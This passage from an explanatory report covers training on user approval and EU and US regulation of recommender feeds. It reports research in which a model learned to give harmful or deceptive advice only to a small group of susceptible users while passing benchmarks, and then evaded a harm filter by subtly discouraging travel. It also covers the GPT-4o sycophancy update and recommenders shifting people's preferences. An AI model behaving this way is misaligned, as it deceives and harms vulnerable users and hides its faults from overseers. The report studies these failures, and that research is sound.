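| Honest advice for everyone | (98 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 100 = 78.8% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | (98 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9) / 100 = 11.6% |
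| Harmful advice for the two, honest advice for the rest | (98 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9) / 100 = 80.2% |

Targeting gives the highest average, so training moves towards it. Approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points, which staff would probably take for an ordinary improvement.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding conventional safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, so the model looked safer than it was.

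Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. This is much harder for users to notice than a false confirmation, which they would soon have discovered.

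The experiment shows what training does if users with these weaknesses exist, but not how common such users are, because the researchers designed the weaknesses themselves. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human raters' judgments made a model's wrong answers more convincing. That study supports the general mechanism but not the targeting of particular users, since a model usually has no information about a paid rater.

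### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to the GPT-4o model exposed hundreds of millions of people to a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals with different weights, much as a feed ranker combines predictions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

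OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The episode is good evidence that approval signals can go wrong in a real product, but it does not isolate their effect.

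Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but offline tests looked good and users in a small A/B test liked it. The launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on 24 April, changed the system prompt three days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on 28 April. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test is positive.

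*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. This matters for feeds too, because platforms that don't want to rely on clicks alone often use deliberate judgments such as ratings. The GPT-4o update shows that these can also fail once a model is trained on them.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on approval. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to support people's well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through each stage of training in fully open models and found that it arose mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before any training on people's preferences. Both can be partly right, since pre-training may explain why most chatbots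 flatter people somewhat, but OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic through changes after pre-training.

Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a 2026 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A test that measures only average behaviour could easily miss such differences.

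OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it also rewards a model for changing what satisfies them.

### Does a recommender gain by changing what people want?

The worry that recommenders will change people's preferences in order to satisfy them rests on four premises:

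1. What a feed shows people changes what they want to see.
2. Some wants produce more engagement than others, for example because more content exists to satisfy them.
3. The recommender's reward adds up engagement over a long period, counting each click by what the person wants at that moment.
4. Training is good enough to find the items that move people towards the more engaging wants.

If all four hold, the recommender will tend to move people, even though no engineer intended it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, put this in mathematical form. A person's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, u(t), and an item's features are another list, x(t). Engagement is the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up, and a long-term recommender maximises the total:

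total engagement = u(1)·x(1) + u(2)·x(2) + … + u(T)·x(T)

The items shown affect later values of u. In an invented example, a cooking video is always worth 0.6 to a viewer. An angry political video is worth 0.2 at first, but each one she watches raises the value of the next by 0.2, up to 1. Over three videos, cooking totals 1.8 and politics 1.2, so a recommender that plans three videos ahead shows cooking. Over ten, cooking totals 6 and politics 8, so one that plans ten ahead shows politics. By her original preferences, those ten political videos are worth only 2 in total.

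Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with more realistic choices. They also tested a penalised recommender, which was rewarded for recommending items that people would have valued under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
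| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less. The researchers chose a setup that rewarded shifting preferences, so the simulation shows that the argument is coherent but not that real feeds behave this way.

| Premise | Evidence so far | Untested for feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds change what people want | Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed some political attitudes and whom people followed | Whether people came to want different posts |
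| Some wants produce more engagement | Carroll and colleagues assumed it in their simulation | Whether changing one person's wants raises that person's engagement |
| The reward covers a long period | Netflix favours viewing associated with members returning | Whether any platform's reward looks far enough ahead for influence to pay |
| Training finds the way | Language models learned manipulative replies, even for 2% of users | Whether a recommender limited to existing items can find a slow route |

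The experiments with language models mainly support the last premise, and only over short exchanges. Williams and colleagues say their model exploited flaws in how users gave feedback, which is different from changing what users wanted. For example, a traveller who gives a thumbs-up to a false confirmation still wants the ticket. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, though training was unstable at that length. El and Zou's personas never changed. Wei and colleagues' juror, which was a language model, changed its belief about only a single case.

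*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that has learned someone's values and weaknesses could gradually shift their preferences in commercially or politically useful directions. A model that writes for one person has many more ways to do this than a ranker choosing from a fixed set of items, which makes the last premise more plausible for generated feeds. But the warning is a prediction, and the other premises would still need evidence.

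A platform could test the argument by randomly assigning new users to a recommender trained on the next click or one trained on engagement over several months. At the start, researchers would ask both groups which changes in their tastes they would welcome. A year later, both groups would rate the same set of posts. If the long-term group's tastes had moved further towards the most engaging posts, against its earlier wishes, that would be strong evidence that the incentive matters in practice.

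Even then, people could disagree about whether the change was harmful. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them after seeing some. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his wishes at the time, and showing him each later one scores +100, so a system that maximizes the total over more than two steps will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Judging everything by his initial wishes prevents this. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies at the start, a system following this rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allowed some unwanted influence or was so cautious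 that in many situations the system could do nothing.

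## European and American law on recommender systems

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on recommender systems, requires companies to explain their recommenders. The largest platforms must also offer an alternative and look for harm. The law doesn't specify what a feed should maximise. Its strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, X, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

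### Explaining a ranker

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to describe the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. These are the criteria that matter most in choosing items, not the numbers inside a neural network. The terms must also give the reasons for the criteria's relative importance and any options users have to change them.

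If a ranker uses a weighted sum, the platform can list the predicted actions and explain the scoring weights, which X now publishes. If the ranker is a neural network, users would learn nothing from its billion learned numbers. Engineers could instead remove one kind of input at a time and count how many recommendations change. If removing viewing history replaces seven of the top ten videos in an average feed, and removing location replaces one, the platform can truthfully say that history matters much more. Explaining why it matters more is harder, because an engineer can give a reason for counting a reply ten times as much as a like, but a network relies on viewing history because doing so improved its predictions during training. An honest explanation would therefore have to name the training objective, such as predicting clicks.

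A prompt is easier to read but could mislead people. If LinkedIn copied the percentages from 360Brew's toy prompt into its terms and the model's recommendations didn't follow them, the terms would be false. A platform would need to test how a prompt affects recommendations before describing it. For an agent like CORAL, the terms could describe the agent's goal and limits instead of its current settings.

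### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Platforms usually comply by offering a feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first.

Deleting a member's history from a language model's prompt wouldn't necessarily avoid profiling. If the prompt still contains the member's job title and the model uses it to guess what the member wants to read, that is probably profiling too. It is less clear whether using a typed request counts. Ranking posts by their fit with the word "baseball" resembles a search, but a platform that stores the request and combines it with other facts about the person is building a profile.

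The option of a non-profiled feed also has to be usable. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep such a feed on Facebook and Instagram. The apps had been switching people back to the default. Meta said it would appeal.

### Looking for harm

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and these measures can include changing the recommender.

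TikTok's 2025 report shows that a risk assessment can reveal little about a recommender. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok gave one set of ratings to a whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", so readers can't see how it rated the recommender's part. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos that are allowed individually but may be harmful in bulk. TikTok's evidence about the remaining risk included removals of rule-breaking videos, but Isola notes that removals don't show whether someone still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

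A better test would measure the sequence of recommendations. Suppose 1,000 test accounts each watch three sad videos to the end. Without dispersion, 200 of them get at least ten more sad videos in their next 100 recommendations. With dispersion, 150 do, so it prevents a quarter of these cases. The test works equally well on an embedding table, a fine-tuned language model or a prompt, because it measures only the recommendations.

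Platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Replacing the ranker with a language model could easily qualify. A short edit to a prompt might also qualify, since it can change what the model recommends on every screen that uses the prompt. The DSA doesn't specify which changes are large enough, but staff could run the 1,000-account test on each new version to decide whether it needs an assessment.

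Companies can also leave a system out of their reports. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) says that X's three annual reports didn't assess Grok as a risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to include it either way. When a platform gets its labels from another company's model, the same question will arise of whether its reports must cover that model.

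### Auditors and researchers

Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. Auditors can check a filter by reading its code, but to check a neural network they need to run it on chosen inputs. They also need saved copies of past models, prompts and settings, or they can test only the version running during the audit.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission's 2025 rules for these requests list examples of such data, including A/B test results and records of what individuals saw. These records would let researchers study millions of feeds, whereas the teams that studied X relied on a few hundred volunteers with browser extensions. Article 40(12) covers data that is already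 public, such as posts and their like counts. Article 40 does not require platforms to publish their model parameters.

### What the Commission has decided

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, fining X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. Data access accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). The decision didn't cover how X ranks posts.

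X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's decision against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In September 2026 the American government applied to join the case on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) calls the case the first challenge to DSA enforcement to reach that court. The department objects mainly to the Commission's reach over American companies and to its treatment of Musk and his other firms as part of the "provider". A ruling on those points could decide who pays but would leave the duties on recommenders largely unchanged.

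In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix problems with its advertising archive and researcher access, although the board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X must carry out the plan within six months, and an outside audit will follow.

The European Commission's investigation of X's recommender began in December 2023 and is still open. The Commission widened it in January 2026 to cover X's switch to a "Grok-based recommender system", according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. X has to assess the new system's risks whether X reused Grok's parameters or only its architecture.

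| Case | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising archive, researcher access | Decided; €120 million fine under challenge in court |
| X: recommender | Under investigation |
| X: Grok's features | Under investigation |
| TikTok: addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" in For You | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Meta: addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
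| Meta: "rabbit holes" | Under investigation |

Preliminary findings are accusations. The company can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and it can then go to court.

### The challenge to engagement ranking

In February the European Commission objected to TikTok's combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a personalised recommender. It made a similar case against Meta in July. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

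The November findings against TikTok deal with the recommender itself. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to analyse about 20,000 videos, chosen because they were legal and within TikTok's rules. The investigators concluded that dispersion doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "not interested" loses its effect after a while. Officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

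The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. To do this in a recommender like YouTube's, engineers would have to change the training reward as well as the scoring weights. They would also have to give a user's "no more of this" more weight than what that user watches later.

A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would forbid platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when recommending content to children. A platform that gave survey answers a 1% weight in its score would no longer rely solely on engagement, but the order of its feed would hardly change. A rule requiring other signals to have a minimum effect on what children see would be harder to evade.

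TikTok's case also complicates the advice to keep long-term holdout groups. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 had been in a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had not given that group changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A holdout is the best way to learn whether a safeguard works, but keeping one this large leaves many people without protection. A platform could use a smaller group, exclude minors and end the test once the benefit is clear.

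Some lawyers doubt that the DSA supports such far-reaching demands. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the findings against Meta contestable. Articles 34 and 35 don't ban infinite scroll or engagement ranking, so a company can argue that it should be the one to choose among effective safeguards. The Commission's claim that a risk report left out important evidence is easier to prove than its claim that only a redesign would be sufficient. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

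### Who answers for a modified model?

The DSA applies to whoever runs the platform, wherever its model came from. The EU's AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Models that pose systemic risk, including open-source ones, need further testing and security. The law presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

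A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set the threshold at a modification that uses a third of the original model's training computation. The company's duties, such as documenting the added training data, then cover only its own changes, unless the model poses systemic risk.

A standard estimate of training computation is:

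operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A company that trains the whole model further crosses the threshold at a third of the original number of tokens, because the number of parameters cancels out. LinkedIn's feed retriever started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta trained its model of that size on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 3 trillion. LinkedIn fine-tuned on 5 million pairs of members and posts. Even at 5,000 tokens a pair, the total would be 25 billion tokens, less than 1% of the threshold. LinkedIn therefore wouldn't become the provider of a general-purpose model, though it would still have all its DSA duties.

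A heavier adaptation could come closer. If the modifier can't find out how much computation the original used, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Mixtral 8x22B, the starting point for 360Brew, has 39 billion active parameters, and Mistral hasn't published its training computation. Assuming that it doesn't pose systemic risk, the lower figure applies:

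3.3 × 10²² / (6 × 39 × 10⁹) ≈ 140 billion tokens

YouTube's continued pre-training used 260 billion tokens. A company that trained Mixtral on that many tokens and offered the result in the EU would exceed the threshold, even if the true figure for Mixtral would have set the threshold much higher.

A company might reduce its duties under the AI Act by damaging its model's general abilities. Under the Act, a general-purpose model must be able to do a wide range of tasks, and a recommender that can no longer use English and can only generate video IDs arguably doesn't qualify.

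Job recommenders face separate rules, because the AI Act classes systems that target job advertisements or evaluate candidates as high-risk. These rules depend on the system's purpose, so a developer can't avoid them by fine-tuning a model only lightly. The EU has postponed them to December 2027.

### Feeds for American minors

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA. New York and California have passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for people under 18 unless a parent consents. Both define such a feed as one that selects or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Neither law's restrictions depend on whether the ranker uses a language model or has harmed anyone. Feeds that show posts from followed accounts in chronological order remain legal.

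New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. The state's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the act takes effect 180 days after she issues final ones. California's SB 976 at first applies only where a platform knows a user is a minor. From January 2027, platforms must take reasonable steps to determine users' ages.

Both laws make exceptions for requests for specific posts or authors. On a plain reading, these exceptions do not cover a written control such as a stored request for "more baseball", so a 15-year-old would need a parent's consent for a feed that followed it. The Commission, by contrast, wants TikTok to rely more on such requests.

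### Two verdicts on design

Other cases have gone to juries. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a 20-year-old woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Google said it would appeal, and Meta disputed the verdict.

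A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating New Mexico's consumer protection law. That case was about child exploitation and what Meta had told the public about safety. Meta said it would appeal.

Neither verdict was about the recommender alone. The Los Angeles case also covered features such as autoplay and notifications, and the jury didn't have to decide how much harm the ranking caused by itself. Jury verdicts don't bind other courts, though the Los Angeles trial was a test case for many similar suits and its verdict may affect settlements.

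Section 230, a US federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge in Los Angeles therefore told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos the woman had seen. Setting content aside is fairly easy when assessing infinite scroll, which works the same way whatever is on the screen, but much harder with a recommender, whose effect depends on which posts it repeats. The Commission's case against TikTok is about repeated videos on sadness and body image, and an American plaintiff who made the same argument would face a Section 230 defense.

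### Is a feed speech?

Platforms also argue that choosing and ordering posts is speech, like editing a newspaper, and that the First Amendment protects it from the state. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to a feed. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online".

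NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, used the same argument against California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The court held that whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about each platform, so NetChoice couldn't defeat the feed restriction for all of them at once. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own suits, in which courts can examine how each feed works.

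A platform can also lose its immunity through the speech argument. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 doesn't cover them, because it protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a different appeals court disagreed and held that Section 230 barred a suit over Facebook's algorithm.

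Language models make it harder to decide whether a feed is the platform's own expression. A ranker trained only to predict clicks is close to the kind of feed that the Supreme Court left undecided. A platform has a better claim to be expressing a view if its staff write a prompt telling the model to favour constructive posts. But in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what counts as hateful. A court could answer by looking at how closely staff define the standard and check the results. A platform would then have better evidence that the feed expressed its own judgment if it had tested its prompt, which it would need to do anyway to make an accurate disclosure under Article 27.
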